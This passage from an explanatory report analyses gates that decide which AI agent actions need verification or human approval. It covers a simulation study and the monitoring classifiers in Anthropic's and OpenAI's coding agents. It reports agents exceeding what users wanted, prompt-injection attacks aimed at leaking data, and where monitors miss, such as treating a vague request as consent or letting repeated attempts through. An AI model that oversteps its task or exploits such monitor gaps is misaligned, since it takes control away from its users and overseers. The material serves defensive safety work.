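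Zhang and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with different random numbers. Each run had 6,000 test tasks of 20 calls each, or 120,000 calls. Of these, 58% only read data, 28% made reversible changes and 14% made irreversible ones. A task had a severe failure if at least one call with a true consequence of 0.45 or more went wrong. Every gate in the table used the same amount of computing, except in the first row.

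| How the gate chooses | Tasks with a severe failure | Average harm per task | Tasks without any error | Calls sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 32.76% | 0.428 | 29.5% | 0% |
| By probability of failure | 14.75% | 0.184 | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| By consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| By probability × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| By total cost (CASEL) | 7.02% | 0.123 | 47.0% | 8.7% |
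| CASEL with verification only | 15.53% | 0.194 | 46.6% | 0% |
| CASEL with a harm budget | 11.82% | 0.167 | 45.8% | 4.3% |

CASEL halved the rate of severe failures compared with a gate based only on the probability of failure. It completed slightly fewer tasks without error because it did less to prevent minor mistakes. Most of the improvement came from taking consequences into account at all. Multiplying probability by consequence led to even fewer severe failures than CASEL and about the same average harm, but it sent 45% more calls to a person, so CASEL's more elaborate calculation mainly saves people's time.

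The gate based only on consequences had the fewest severe failures. It sent 13.8% of calls to a person, almost as many as the 14% that were irreversible, so a company could get a similar result by requiring approval for every irreversible action. That rule would need only a reliable label, such as a Reversibility Class, not an estimate of probability. However, among the gates with access to every safeguard, this one had the highest rate of tasks with at least one error, since it left little effort for catching ordinary mistakes.

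The test of CASEL with verification as its only safeguard shows how much the results depend on the safeguards available. Zhang and colleagues describe this test as removing the gate's use of reversibility, but it also removes sandboxes and human approval. In the simulation, verification misses 42% of errors. Even a gate that verified every call had severe failures in 15.47% of tasks, so no method of choosing which calls to verify could have done much better than the 15.53% in the table.

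The harm budget did worse because once a task had used up its allowance of estimated harm, every later call needed a safeguard, even a nearly harmless one. Since the total amount of computing was fixed, this left less for dangerous calls. The budget also failed to keep harm within its limit. On 54% of the calls that ran unsupervised, the true expected harm was higher than the estimate the gate counted against the budget. With a limit of 0.04 per task, the actual harm from these calls was 10% over the limit. However, the simulated agent never split a large action into small ones, so the simulation didn't test the main reason for having a budget.

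### What the simulation assumed

Zhang and colleagues assumed each safeguard's effectiveness rather than measuring it, with a sandbox letting through 15% of errors and human approval only 4%. The figure for approval looks optimistic, because participants in Yan's experiment often approved a simulated assistant's attempts to go beyond its task. When Zhang and colleagues made every safeguard half as effective, CASEL's rate of severe failures tripled to 21%. The gate based on probability alone still did worse, at 24.3%, but the gap was much smaller.

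Halving the consequence estimates had a similar effect, raising CASEL's rate to 18.8%. One likely reason is that the gate can require a person's approval only when the estimated consequence is at least 0.55. Most irreversible calls had a true consequence between 0.55 and 1, so halving the estimates would put nearly all of them below that cutoff. Fixed classes make this kind of error worse because a moderate underestimate can remove a safeguard completely.

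More checks can't prevent mistakes that come from unclear instructions. Zhang and colleagues simulated such instructions by leaving out part of the user's intention in 10% of calls. Letting the gate ask the user what they meant cut severe failures from 18.5% to 8.4% with the same amount of computing.

The gate can also work with a certified limit ε on the average harm of unsupervised calls. With 40,000 calibration records, the Hoeffding margin kept it from certifying any limit below 1.4%. At 1.5% the gate could run unchanged, with 69% of calls unsupervised, but at 1.4% it had to reduce that share to 62%. Four times as many records halved the margin and allowed a limit of 0.9%, but at 0.8% only 8 of the 20 runs produced a certificate. The true average harm never exceeded the certified limit. Certifying a limit of 0.25%, the email's break-even value, would require more than 400,000 records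 even if none showed harm.

The failure probability δ was 10% for every call, whether it was a web search or an irreversible transfer. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the certified limit in their main comparison, so δ didn't affect the results in the table. The simulation supports giving more scrutiny to actions with worse consequences, but neither it nor the exploding bandit experiment tested a δ that becomes smaller as the stakes rise.

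### Gates in coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI both use gates in their coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system with three levels. Tools that can't change anything run without a check. Edits to files within the user's project also run without a check, because the user can review and undo them. A separate language model, the classifier, checks everything else, including web requests and commands that could delete data. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that this system was the default setting in Claude Code by August 2026.

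The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. Its quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and its slower second stage reconsiders only those actions.

| Test | Share of actions | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
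| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced unnecessary interruptions by about 95% but let through two to three times as many dangerous actions. Every flagged action goes to the second stage, however much harm it could do. A stakes-dependent version could send the most harmful flagged actions straight to a person, which would keep the first stage's lower miss rate for those actions.

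In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. This suggests that a gate should require clearer consent when more is at stake. A vague request may be enough for editing a file, but deleting a database should require an explicit instruction that names it.

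*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's gate for its coding agent, Codex. Most actions run in a sandbox without review. When an action would reach outside the sandbox, a second agent considers what the user asked for and how much damage the action could do. OpenAI's developer guide, *Auto-review*, lists destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage among those the gate should block. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the gate denied seven.

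On artificial test cases, the gate blocked 90.3% of actions that went too far without the user's permission, and 99.3% of attacks that used hidden instructions to try to make the agent run malicious code, reveal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that deleted or altered data, the second figure fell to 90.2%. They explain that the gate let such attacks through mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. A gate's measured error rate therefore depends on where its designers draw the line for serious harm. The test cases also differ, so these figures can't show whether OpenAI's gate is more reliable than Anthropic's.

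Both gates check riskier actions more closely, as a δ schedule would, but neither company states a δ or a certified harm limit for its gate. Trębacz and colleagues say they don't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees, and Anthropic warns against using its gate to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The published miss rates can't replace δ because they measure the share of dangerous actions that a gate allows, while the company needs the probability that an allowed action is dangerous. If one in 1,000 actions that reach the classifier is dangerous and the miss rate is 17%, about one in 5,900 allowed actions is dangerous. If those odds applied to both the email and the deletion, the email would be well within its break-even limit of one in 400, but the deletion's risk would be 17 times its limit of one in 100,000.

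Repeated attempts raise the chance that a dangerous action gets through. Anthropic's gate prompts the agent to look for a safer approach after a refusal and stops it after three refusals in a row. If the agent proposed a dangerous action each time and the gate's misses were independent, at least one of three attempts would get through about 43% of the time.

The miss rate is also uncertain. A result of 17% from only 52 actions is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. To show with 95% confidence that a gate misses fewer than 1% of dangerous actions, a company would need about 300 real examples with no misses. Such examples are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in ordinary use and someone has to notice.
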